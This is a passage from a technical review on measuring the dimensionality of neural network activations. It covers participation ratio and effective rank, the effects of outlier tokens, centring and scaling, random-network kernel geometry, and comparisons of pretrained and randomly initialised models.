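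Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token can force almost all of a text's spectrum into one component. They use an uncentred matrix with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The top component captures at least as much as any other direction, including the direction of the first token. That direction captures all of M, plus a fraction α of R that depends on how closely the other tokens align with it. The top-component share is therefore

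$$p_1 \geq \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then M is 10,000 and R is 99, so the top share is at least 99%, even if the other vectors are at right angles to the first. PR is then at most 1.02, however varied the other 99 vectors are. Centring across the text's tokens barely changes this, because it shortens the first vector by only about 1%.

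Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by removing the part of the first layer's computation that makes the first token so large. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In two Pythia models, the large activations appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, so a randomly initialised copy would lack them. A comparison of raw activations could make it look as if pretraining had concentrated the whole layer's variance in one direction, when most of the difference came from a single token in each text.

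Wang's measurements on about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts show how large this effect can be. At layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B, one direction held 99.5% of the variance and the effective rank was 1.06. When Wang divided each token's vector by its root mean square, which gives all tokens the same length, the top share fell to 5.8% and the effective rank rose to 309. These top shares imply that PR rose from about 1.01 to between 17 and 297.

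In the last layer, the same step left the effective rank at about 192. Wang took these activations after the model's final normalisation, so there was little to correct. The middle layer therefore seems to have far fewer dimensions than the last on raw activations, but has more on normalised ones.

Scaling all tokens to the same length also discards differences in length between ordinary tokens, and it suppresses large activations that the model may depend on. It seems best to report PR with and without this scaling, or to leave out the outlier tokens and say so.

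### Standardising each unit

Another common step is to divide each unit's centred activations by their standard deviation, so that every unit has a variance of 1. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units, one with a variance of 10,000 and the rest with a variance of 1. This step raises the layer's PR from 1.02 to 100.

Standardising limits the influence of outlier units. If large activations occur in only two of 1,024 units, those two can contribute no more than 2/1,024 of the total variance after standardising. But it also makes a nearly inactive unit count as much as a very active one. Wang avoids standardising because the differences in variance between units are part of what the spectrum is meant to measure. Standardising also makes PR depend on the choice of axes, which it otherwise doesn't.

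The choice of measure and preprocessing affects which layers seem to stand out. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing layers in seven video and multimodal models: RankMe on the raw activations, and effective rank on centred, standardised activations. Over 21 combinations of model and task, the layers chosen by RankMe scored on average 1.4 percentage points below the best available layer, while those chosen by effective rank scored 4.0 points below it. The two measures must therefore have chosen different layers in some cases. They differ in centring, in scaling and in whether they square the singular values, so the result does not show which difference mattered.

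### Which tokens become rows

Researchers must choose which tokens from each text to include in the activation matrix. If every token is a row, the first token's very large activation can dominate the variance. If each text contributes only its last token, the first token is usually left out. If each text contributes only its first token, the large activation is nearly the same in every row, and centring removes most of it.

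If the first token of each text has a large activation, averaging over all the tokens could make the top component mainly reflect the length of the texts. An activation of 1,000, for example, adds 20 to the average of a 50-token text and 10 to that of a 100-token text. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues leave out padding (the filler that makes texts equally long) and special tokens, such as the marker for the beginning of a text, before they average.

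Leaving out special tokens does not always remove the outliers. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has its large activations at the first full stop if there is no beginning-of-sequence token. Adding that token at the start moves them to it, and inserting it after the full stop produces them at both the full stop and the token. In Llama 2, they depend on the starting position and not on the token. Checking the length of every token's vector is safer than assuming where the outliers are.

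The choice of tokens may also explain conflicting results about layers. Chun and colleagues used centred activations from the last token of each sentence and found that PR in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used uncentred activations from all tokens, including the first token's huge activation, and found very low entropy through most layers of Llama 3. These differences seem the most likely reason for the disagreement, although the two groups also used different texts. Chakraborty and colleagues, who pooled token vectors, found a dip in PR in the middle layers of all eight of their models.

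### Smooth sequences

The bias formula assumes independent inputs. Successive video frames, overlapping windows of a time series and neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent inputs.

Suppose the activations of a very wide layer are pure noise, but each time step has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. The squared cosine between steps k apart is then about 0.81^k. Averaging this over all pairs of 1,000 steps gives a PR of about 105, the same as for about 105 independent inputs, whereas 1,000 steps of independent noise would give nearly 1,000.

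A random walk is a more extreme case, because each position is the previous one plus a random step. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed in 2018 that PCA gives such a walk a very concentrated spectrum, even in a very high-dimensional space. For a long walk, component k holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components therefore hold about 61%, 15% and 7%, and PR is 2.5, even though every step goes in a new random direction.

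The principal components of the walk also look meaningful. Positions close in time are close in space, so the direction of greatest variance separates the start of the walk from its end. The walk's position along this direction follows half a cosine wave over time. The next component separates the middle from both ends and follows a full wave. Plotting one component against the other gives a smooth parabola, which a researcher could easily mistake for an orderly path the network had learned. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied the path of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics is the same for activations.

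Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that smoothness alone can produce wave-like components in data that contain no oscillation, as can a pattern that occurs at slightly different times in different recordings. Shinn calls these waves phantom oscillations and warns that ordinary cross-validation does not detect them, because held-out data are just as smooth. A better control is to run the same analysis on artificial data that are equally smooth but otherwise random. If the artificial data give a similar top-component share and similar curves, neither the share nor the curves are evidence of learned structure.

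### Settings that must match

A fair comparison between a pretrained network and a random one keeps the following settings the same:

| Setting | What to match |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The same texts, images or recordings, and the same number of them |
| Rows | The same token positions or the same pooling, with the same tokens left out |
| Time steps | The same spacing and overlap between windows |
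| Layer | The same depth, and the same side of any normalisation step |
| Centring | Each network's own mean, subtracted from each unit |
| Scaling | The same rule for tokens and units, with the factors computed separately for each network |
| Estimator | The same formula and the same correction for sample size |

Even with matching settings, a small sample shrinks the measured gap between the two networks, because it biases the estimate more for the network with more dimensions. Researchers who can't use the corrected estimator can repeat the measurement with twice as many inputs. If the gap grows, the first sample was too small to measure it.

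## The geometry that random weights produce

In a wide layer of an untrained network, the angles between activation vectors depend on the architecture, the inputs and, for some activation functions, the scale of the weights, but barely on the particular draw of random weights. The network's participation ratio (PR) therefore depends on its design and its data, and can be anywhere from 1 to the maximum.

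### The angle between two inputs

In a layer of ReLU units, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two inputs, x and y, have length 1 and an angle θ between them, so their cosine similarity is c = cos θ.

The cosine between the two output vectors depends on the product of each unit's two outputs, averaged over all units. In a wide layer this average is close to its expected value, just as the average of many dice rolls is close to 3.5. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022) gives the general result that the similarity between two activation vectors converges to a fixed function of the inputs as the layers get wider.

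To find the expected value, note that only the part of a unit's weight vector in the plane of x and y affects the two sums. This part has a random length r, whose square averages 2, and a direction φ that is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. Measured from x, the pre-activations are r cos φ and r cos(φ − θ). Both are positive only if φ is between θ − π/2 and π/2, so the expected product is

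$$\frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi-\theta)\,d\varphi=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}$$

For θ = 0 this equals 1/2, which is the mean squared output of a unit. Dividing by it gives the cosine after the layer:

$$\kappa(c)=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

This function is the arc-cosine kernel (a kernel measures the similarity of two inputs). In 2009, Cho and Saul introduced the family of kernels it belongs to. Their paper *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) describes these kernels as mimicking the computation in large neural networks.

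Identical inputs stay identical, since κ(1) = 1. Opposite inputs end up at right angles, because no unit is active for both. Inputs at right angles end up with a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32. This cosine is positive because a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, and ReLU outputs are never negative, so no products cancel.

The next layer applies the same function again, and the cosine keeps rising:

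| Random ReLU layers | Cosine between inputs that start at right angles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

According to *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), 100 layers compress cosines from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0.996 to 1.

The scale of the weights makes no difference here, because doubling them doubles every output, but it does matter for S-shaped activation functions. With the error function, a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.50, 0.47 or 0.35 when the variance of the pre-activations is 0.01, 1 or 100, according to the formulas in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*. Small weights keep each unit in its nearly linear range, which preserves angles, while large weights push inputs apart.

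### From angles to a covariance spectrum

The lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them determine the covariance spectrum. For P inputs, the inner products between the centred activation vectors form a P × P matrix. Dividing its nonzero eigenvalues by P gives the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In the wide limit, the kernel determines these inner products, so two random draws of the weights give the same spectrum.

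The inputs then determine whether the cloud is spread out or nearly one-dimensional. For example, an untrained language model assigns roughly orthogonal vectors to 1,000 different tokens, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If 1,000 inputs are exactly orthogonal, every pair has a cosine of 0.74 after five very wide ReLU layers. The centred PR is 999 at every depth, as in the earlier centring example. Without centring, PR would fall from 1,000 to 1.8 over those five layers.

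Now suppose the 1,000 inputs are pictures of two kinds, 500 of each. Pictures of the same kind have a cosine of 0.99, and pictures of different kinds have a cosine of 0. The centred PR is 1.04 for the inputs, 1.06 after one layer, 1.14 after five and 1.26 after ten. So the same random network's representations would seem nearly isotropic (equally spread in all directions) for the tokens and nearly one-dimensional for the pictures.

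Pictures that differ only in brightness are a more extreme case. If a ReLU network has no biases (constants added to the pre-activations), multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies every layer's activations by the same number. The activations for these pictures therefore lie on a straight line, and their PR is exactly 1 at any width and depth.

The choice of rows matters in the same way. If each text contributes only its last token, and every text ends with a full stop, all the rows start from the same token vector. Any variation between rows must then come from the position of the last token or from the text's other tokens through attention.

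A random ReLU layer can add dimensions to those of its inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the principal components of the layer's output are sine and cosine waves around that circle. The two waves with one cycle account for 42% of the variance each, the two with two cycles for 7.6% each, and the two with four cycles for 0.3% each. PR rises from 2 to 2.7. On a sphere, the equivalent components are spherical harmonics, as *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021) explains.

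For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in a large number of dimensions d, a short calculation gives PR. The kernel can be expanded as

$$\kappa(c)=\frac{1}{\pi}+\frac{c}{2}+\frac{c^2}{2\pi}+\dots$$

Centring removes nearly all of the constant term, leaving a total variance of 1 − 1/π, or 0.68. The linear term spreads a variance of 0.5 evenly over d directions, and the curved terms spread the other 0.18 over so many directions that they add almost nothing to the sum of squared variances. PR is therefore about 0.68²/(0.5²/d), or 1.9d, so a wide random layer can nearly double the dimensionality of its inputs.

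### Residual connections, normalisation and attention

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* shows that, if the block's weights are random, the cosine between the sums for two inputs is a weighted average of the cosine between the block's inputs and the cosine between its outputs, with weights proportional to the squared lengths of those vectors. Suppose each block normalises its input, so that every block adds a vector of the same length. For inputs that start at right angles, the cosine after ten blocks is 0.44, compared with 0.87 without residual connections. Each later block changes the cosine less, because it adds to a longer vector.

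The effect of normalisation depends on its type and where it is applied. Scaling every vector to the same length leaves the angles unchanged. Layer normalisation also subtracts each vector's mean across units. When applied directly to the outputs of a wide random ReLU layer, it removes the component that all the vectors share, so inputs at right angles stay at right angles. Transformers normally apply layer normalisation after a further random matrix has rotated the shared component away from the direction of equal activations, so most of that component remains. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean across inputs, which has the same effect as centring.

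Self-attention multiplies the vectors of the tokens in a text by a matrix, then replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the results. If the weights are nearly uniform, as they are when the random query and key matrices are small, every token gets almost the same average, which is called rank collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) attributes the main result to Dong and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that attention without residual connections approaches rank one doubly exponentially in depth. For example, if every layer cubed an error of 0.5, the error would be about 0.002 after two layers and less than a hundred-millionth after three.

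Residual connections greatly slow the process by which tokens become alike. If 100 token vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their average has a length of only 0.1. Adding a randomly rotated copy of the average to every token raises the cosine between tokens from 0 to 0.01. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) analyses a 60-layer BERT model and finds that sufficiently strong residual connections keep tokens distinct. It also describes the opposite failure, entropy collapse, in which each token attends to very few others. Models that started in either state failed to train.

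Rank collapse concerns the tokens within one text, so it does not imply a low PR across texts. Each text could collapse to its own vector, and a table with one row per text could still have a high PR. If the table instead had one row per token, the collapse would remove the variation within texts but leave the variation between them.

Untrained transformers also tend to be anisotropic, with activation vectors that point in similar directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found this tendency in untrained layers and concluded that the distribution of the training data cannot be the only cause of anisotropy. A high average cosine similarity in a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that training had an effect, unless the untrained model's average is much lower.

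### Random recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can stay active without any input. Each row of the activation matrix then holds the network's activations at one moment in time. In *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2022) calculated PR for a standard recurrent model with N units, an S-shaped activation function and independent random weights with variance g²/N. The activity dies out if g is below 1 and is chaotic if g is above 1.

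In the chaotic state, PR grows in proportion to N but remains a small fraction of it. In very large networks, as the weight strength g increases, this fraction rises toward upper limits of 12.6% for the activations and 6.02% for the pre-activations. Clark and colleagues conclude that only structured weights could raise PR further.

The limit comes from many weak correlations. If all units have the same variance and the correlations between them have a typical size ρ, the earlier trace formula for PR gives, for large N,

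$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{N}=\frac{1}{1+N\rho^2}$$

In a network of 1,000 units, typical correlations of 0.08 lower PR from 1,000 to about 135. Such correlations are easy to miss between individual pairs of units, but their effects add up across the almost one million off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix.

Just above the onset of chaos, the dimension is much lower. For g = 1 + ε with small ε, PR/N is about ε³/4.27, so a network of 10,000 units has a PR of about 2 at g = 1.1. The components with the most variance are also the slowest, even though the weights contain no slow mechanism.

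The gap between 12.6% and 6.02% shows that PR depends on whether researchers record a unit before or after its activation function. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for every network of the kind it studies except a linear one. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) compares PR with the dimension of the attractor, the set of states the network settles into. The attractor dimension is the same whichever recording is used. As the weight strength g increased, PR, a linear measure of dimension, kept rising, whereas the attractor's intrinsic dimension levelled off and, in one version of the model, fell again beyond g = 10.

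### Untrained networks on real images

Jiao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Flow to Self-Supervised Representations*, measured the effective rank of untrained image networks on five datasets. For each dataset they took two sets of 4,096 images, made two altered versions of every image and passed them through the network. They scaled the outputs to length 1, averaged the two outputs for each image, scaled the average to length 1 and computed the effective rank from the centred covariance.

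| Dataset | Network | Outputs | Effective rank | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 | 48 | 39 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 64 | 48 | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 72 | 54 | 75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 96 | 70 | 73% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 512 | 194 | 38% |

Jiao and colleagues describe the starting geometry on ImageNet as more anisotropic and cone-like. The lower share does not show that the ImageNet images caused this, because the network and the number of outputs also changed. The layer with 512 outputs used a smaller share of its directions than the one with 48, but more directions in total. Isolating the effect of the images would require passing all five datasets through the same network.

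On ImageNet, the effective rank of the outputs for single images rose from 38 to 204 when Jiao and colleagues scaled the outputs to length 1. Differences in length, which brightness or contrast could produce, therefore dominated the raw spectrum. Even after scaling and averaging, the top component accounted for 12.5% of the variance, so PR was at most 64, although the effective rank was 194.

### Why a linear probe works on random features

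Random weights can reshape a cloud of inputs without destroying much information. For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, so if one unit has weights w and another has weights −w, the difference between their outputs is the original weighted sum. A wide random layer is unlikely to contain exact pairs, but combinations of many units can also recover this sum, so a probe can still recover whatever was linearly readable from the inputs.

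A probe on random features can also recover properties that were not linearly readable from the input. Suppose the input is a single number and the units have random biases. Each unit's output is then flat on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. A weighted sum of many such outputs bends at many points, so it can follow any smooth curve closely. A wider layer provides more bends.

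Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) state in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that the inner products between a random layer's feature vectors approach a kernel as the layer gets wider. A linear probe can then recover, as accurately as desired, any property in the family of functions associated with that kernel. In their simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough for a nearly perfect probe. This is one reason probe accuracy needs a control.

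The condition about the kernel's functions matters in the circle example, where a single ReLU layer without biases produces no component with three cycles. No linear probe can therefore recover a three-cycle wave from that layer, however wide it is. Adding a second random layer would make the wave recoverable.

Low variance makes recovery harder but not impossible. The four-cycle waves have about 1/140 of the variance of the one-cycle waves, so a probe needs weights about 12 times as large to read them. Larger weights amplify any noise, so the probe also needs more training examples. In a simple model from *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Regression* (Canatar and Chung, 2025), irrelevant variation of any size causes no error once there are enough examples, provided it is at right angles to the direction that encodes the answer.

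Architecture can matter more than the number of weights. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, passed recordings of particle tracks through two untrained networks, both with 512 outputs. One was a ResNet with 21 million weights. The other was a PointNet, which processes every recorded point separately before pooling, with only 84,000. They trained linear probes on five random versions of each:

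| Task | Most common class | Random ResNet | Random PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four tracks | 51.7% | 52.1% | 87.2% |
| Three particle types and energies | 56.3% | 85.2% | 99.6% |

In PCA plots from another track-counting task, the random ResNet placed most recordings in one compact region and a few far away, while the random PointNet spread them more evenly. An untrained ResNet would therefore be a misleading control for a trained PointNet, even though their outputs have the same width.

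### Choosing a control

Researchers use several controls, and each isolates something different:

| Control | What it keeps | What a difference from the trained network reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Several random seeds | Architecture and initialisation rule | Learned weights, if it exceeds the variation between seeds |
| Shuffled trained weights | The weight values in each layer | The arrangement of those values |
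| Random inputs to the trained network | Architecture and learned weights | Structure in the real inputs |
| Raw pixels or embeddings | The inputs to the first layer | All the layers together, trained or not |

A comparison with random networks needs at least several seeds. In very wide networks, the seeds should give almost the same PR, so a large variation between them suggests that the layers are too narrow for the kernel formulas or that a few units dominate. Only the spectrum is similar across seeds. Each seed's top component is a different combination of units, so averaging components across seeds would be meaningless.

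Shuffling the trained weights within each layer tests whether their arrangement matters. In a plain ReLU network, shuffling may give almost the same geometry as ordinary random initialisation. Each pre-activation is a sum of many terms, so it is approximately normal whatever distribution the weights come from, provided that their mean is zero and no small group of weights dominates. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) studies how the kernel depends on that distribution. Shuffling is more informative in a transformer because it preserves the size of the trained weights, which determines how sharp attention is and how much each block adds to the residual stream. Reporting whether the shuffle moves weights between units is useful, because moving them also evens out differences in scale between units.

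Random inputs need care because they differ in which properties of real data they preserve. Random tokens keep the token vectors but lose word order and word frequencies, while random noise in place of an image keeps only the image's size. A high PR on random inputs may only mean that the inputs vary in many directions. Giving the untrained network the same random inputs makes the result easier to interpret.

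Raw pixels are a natural baseline for images and for probes, because they contain the information available before the first layer. The equivalent baseline in a language model is the token embeddings, but these are also trained. Randomising the whole model therefore removes what both the embeddings and the layers learned. Randomising only the layers separates their contributions. In the earlier test with place names, most of what a probe could recover from the trained embeddings could still be recovered after the random layers.

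## Pretrained networks measured against random ones

Pretraining can either raise or lower the number of directions in which a network's activations vary. When the language model Qwen3-0.6B is given time series, its randomly initialised version has almost nine times the effective rank of its pretrained version. But in most image encoders the pretrained version has the higher participation ratio (PR), in some cases by a factor of more than ten. Which version has more such directions depends on the inputs, the training objective, the layer and the length of training.

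### A language model that reads time series

Roger and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series. They normalised each series, divided the range from −5 to 5 into 1,024 bins and assigned each bin one of the model's existing tokens. One copy of the model started from its pretrained language weights and another from random weights. At each saved checkpoint, they passed 10,000 series through the model and computed the effective rank of the centred activations in all 28 layers. They left out the first position because of its unusual activations. The averages over the layers were:

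| Starting weights | Before training on time series | After training on time series |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 440 | about 10 |
| Pretrained on text | about 50 | about 27 |

The gap changes sign because the first column compares a pretrained network with an untrained one, while the second compares two networks that have both learned to forecast and differ only in their starting points. Papers use "random initialisation" for both comparisons, so readers need to check which one applies.

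The starting value of 440 may mostly reflect how many bins the data use. An untrained model gives its tokens roughly orthogonal vectors. If residual connections carry these vectors through the layers mostly unchanged, each direction's share of the variance roughly equals one token's frequency, and the effective rank is about the exponential of the entropy of those frequencies. For normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, the effective rank would be √(2πe) × 102.4, or about 423. Real series are not normally distributed, and 1,024 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions are not exactly orthogonal, so the close match to 440 is partly luck. Still, a different number of bins would probably have given a very different starting value.

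The pretrained network's effective rank also depends on the inputs. It was about 165 on ordinary text, compared with 50 on time series. Training on time series lowered the effective rank on text to about 25, and the model became much worse at predicting text.

Effective rank fell in every layer of the network that started from random weights. In the pretrained network, it fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones, roughly layers 8 to 17, a difference the averages don't show. A researcher who measured only one of those middle layers would have concluded that fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained network on a new task) spreads the variance out.

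Roger and colleagues also passed a single sine wave through both trained networks and applied PCA to the activations across time steps. In the network trained from scratch, the first two components held 72% to 73% of the variance at layers 8, 13 and 18, and the points formed a clean arc. In the pretrained network, they held only 25% to 41%, and the points formed more complicated loops that differed from layer to layer. The network trained from scratch therefore has the lower PR at these layers, since PR can't exceed 3.9 when the first two components hold 72% of the variance and can't be below 4.8 when they hold 41%.

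Other inputs gave less consistent results. Across five artificial signals at layer 13, the first two components held 62% to 92% of the variance in the network trained from scratch and 34% to 98% in the pretrained one. The variance was therefore more concentrated in the pretrained network for at least one signal.

### Similar relations between inputs, different spectra

Two networks can have very different spectra and still agree on which inputs are similar. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this agreement. For each network, we take the inner product between the centred activation vectors of every pair of inputs. With P inputs, this gives a P × P table for each network, K for one and L for the other. The linear version of CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers:

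$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 if the two networks' activations are uncorrelated. Rotating a cloud of points or multiplying all its activations by the same number does not change CKA. The two networks can have different widths, because the size of the tables depends only on the number of inputs.

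Roger and colleagues report CKA values between 0.855 and 0.988 for the two trained networks at layer 13, across the artificial signals. They conclude that both networks learned nearly the same relations between inputs.

CKA can be high even when the top components' shares of the variance differ this much. Suppose one network has two components with 36% of the variance each and 100 small ones that share the rest equally, while the other has two with 16.5% each and 100 small ones that share the rest equally. The first two components then hold 72% of the variance in one network and 33% in the other, and the PRs are 3.8 and 17. If the two large components arrange the inputs identically in both networks and the small ones are unrelated, CKA is 0.96. Like PR, CKA weights components by their squared variance, so it is least sensitive to the long tail of small components that separates the two spectra.

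By step 4,096, the two networks had reached similar forecasting errors with different geometries, although the pretrained one improved much sooner. These results all come from one small model, one collection of time series and one way of dividing values into bins, so they do not show that language pretraining generally has this effect.

### Image encoders

Kutluozen and colleagues measured PR in three image encoders, each with pretrained and with random weights. DINOv3 and CLIP are transformers with 16-pixel patches, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. DINOv3 was trained to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, and CLIP was trained to match images with their captions. The study used four sets of 20,000 images each. Three are artificial: dSprites contains simple flat shapes, 3D Shapes a coloured object in a room, and MPI3D an object held by a robot arm. The fourth,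 CelebA, contains photographs of faces. For the transformers, the random-weight values are averages over five initialisations.

| Images | Encoder | PR, pretrained | PR, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 6.1 | 18.7 |
| dSprites | ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 16.6 | 2.3 |
| 3D Shapes | ResNet-50 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
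| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 20.8 | 2.6 |
| MPI3D | ResNet-50 | 19.2 | 1.1 |
| CelebA | DINOv3 | 48.2 | 2.5 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 45.6 | 1.8 |

The pretrained encoder has the higher PR in ten of the eleven rows. In their summary of the artificial image sets, Kutluozen and colleagues give a PR of at most 3.8 for random encoders and 8.7 to 16.6 for pretrained ones, but those figures match only the two transformers on 3D Shapes.

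The exception, CLIP on dSprites, is due to the random network. The two pretrained transformers have similar PRs on these images, 4.4 and 6.1, while their random versions differ by a factor of ten. If Kutluozen and colleagues had used the random DINOv3 as the control for CLIP, pretraining would have seemed to triple PR instead of cutting it to a third.

A random encoder can make variance more concentrated than it is in the pixels. On MPI3D, the top four components held 68% of the variance in the shrunken images, 96% in the random DINOv3 and 35% in the pretrained one. The same paper separately measures how much of this variance follows known properties of the objects, as reverse predictivity.

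The opposite signs for time series and images make sense because random networks keep unrelated tokens far apart, while a few large differences dominate among similar pictures. Pretraining therefore had a lot of spread to remove for time series and very little for images.

### Pretraining on retinal waves

The sign can also depend on the pretraining data alone. An early example is *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023). Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity spread across its retinas. Ligeralde and colleagues pretrained an image network, ResNet-18, on films of these waves in mice and on simulated waves, to see whether the waves could prepare a visual system for natural images.

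They used a contrastive objective, which pulls the outputs for matched inputs together and pushes all other outputs apart. Consecutive frames of the same wave counted as matched, and frames from different waves did not. They also pretrained networks on films in which they had shuffled either the pixels within each frame or the order of the frames. Then they measured PR on natural images and trained a linear probe to recognise pictures that had been shifted horizontally or vertically.

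| Pretraining film | PR compared with random weights | Accuracy on shifted pictures compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original waves | Higher | Much higher |
| Pixels shuffled | Lower, close to 1 | Somewhat higher |
| Frames shuffled | Much higher | Lower |

These networks all had the same architecture and objective, so the differences come from the films. Shuffling the pixels destroys every shape and leaves only the overall level and distribution of activity. A network can then match consecutive frames using little more than a single number, which is consistent with a PR close to 1. Shuffling the frames removes the smooth change from one frame to the next. Ligeralde and colleagues suggest that the network then learned features irrelevant to natural images, which raised its PR.

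That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they tested only one architecture with three seeds. The table does rule out the idea that more dimensions are always better, because the network with a PR close to 1 did better than random weights on shifted pictures and the one with the largest PR did worse.

### What concentrates variance and what spreads it

The effect of classification training on PR depends on the number of classes. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse. If a classifier continues to train long after it fits its training data, the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points become equally far apart. With K equally common classes, the variance is then equal along K − 1 directions and zero along all others, so PR is K − 1. If the layer is wide enough, PR is 9 for ten classes and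 999 for a thousand. With ten classes, neural collapse would therefore raise a PR that started at 3 and lower one that started at 50.

Collapse is usually incomplete. Suppose a fraction b of the variance lies between the classes and the rest is spread evenly over D other directions within them. Then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{b^2}{K-1}+\frac{(1-b)^2}{D}$$

With ten classes and D = 500, PR falls from 366 at b = 0.1 to 35 at b = 0.5 and 11 at b = 0.9. In this example, training that separates the classes better lowers PR because the variation within classes is high-dimensional.

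A contrastive objective that pushes every image away from every other treats each image as its own class, so K is the number of images. The objective rewards the network for using as many directions as the layer has. A language model also has to distinguish very many contexts, because different contexts require different predictions.

Many objectives also train a network to remove nuisance variation, meaning differences that don't matter for the training task, such as differences in image brightness. This lowers PR if the variation is spread over many weak directions but raises PR if it lies along one strong direction. Suppose brightness has a variance of 90 along one direction and useful variation has a variance of 0.5 along each of 20 others. PR is about 1.2, and removing brightness raises it to 20. If the nuisance variation instead has a variance of 0.1 along each of 500 directions and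 the useful variation has a variance of 10 along each of five others, PR is about 20, and removing the nuisance variation lowers it to 5. The random image encoders may resemble the first case, since their variance lies mostly along a few directions.

How a network is trained affects how concentrated its variance is, even when the task stays the same. Kutluozen and colleagues simulated a network whose inputs were determined by two hidden numbers, and trained it to report those numbers through a linear readout. The first two components held 25% of the variance with random weights, about 80% after ordinary training, and 99.6% after training with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both trained networks recovered the numbers essentially perfectly. Training concentrated the variance in this simulation, unlike in most of the image comparisons.

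They attribute the effect of weight decay to the large readout weights needed to read a number from a low-variance direction. Weight decay penalises those weights, so the penalty is smaller when the network puts the two numbers in its highest-variance directions.

The difficulty of a prediction task has a similar effect. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, a network receives a position in a row of S positions and a step of up to A positions in either direction, and must predict where the step ends. The positions have unrelated codes, so the inputs don't indicate that they form a row. When A was small compared with S, the last hidden layer had a high PR. Once A was a large enough fraction of S, the PR dropped sharply and the activations lined up in the order of the positions.

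For positions arranged in a circle, the paper derives a formula for the dimensionality of the best linear predictor:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{S^3}{(2A+1)(S^2+2AS+S-4A^2-4A-1)}$$

This applies the PR formula to the singular values of the predictor's matrix, so the result is not the PR of the activations. With 100 positions, this value falls from 32 to 4.1 to 1.6 as the maximum step length rises from 1 to 10 to 25. As the steps get longer, one direction, which adds the position to the step, becomes useful for more of the predictions. Deep linear networks also tend towards solutions with few directions, which strengthens the effect.

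### The choice of layer

The gap can vary greatly within a single network. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts the components needed for 90% of the variance in each of the 24 layers of TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table after reading labelled examples.

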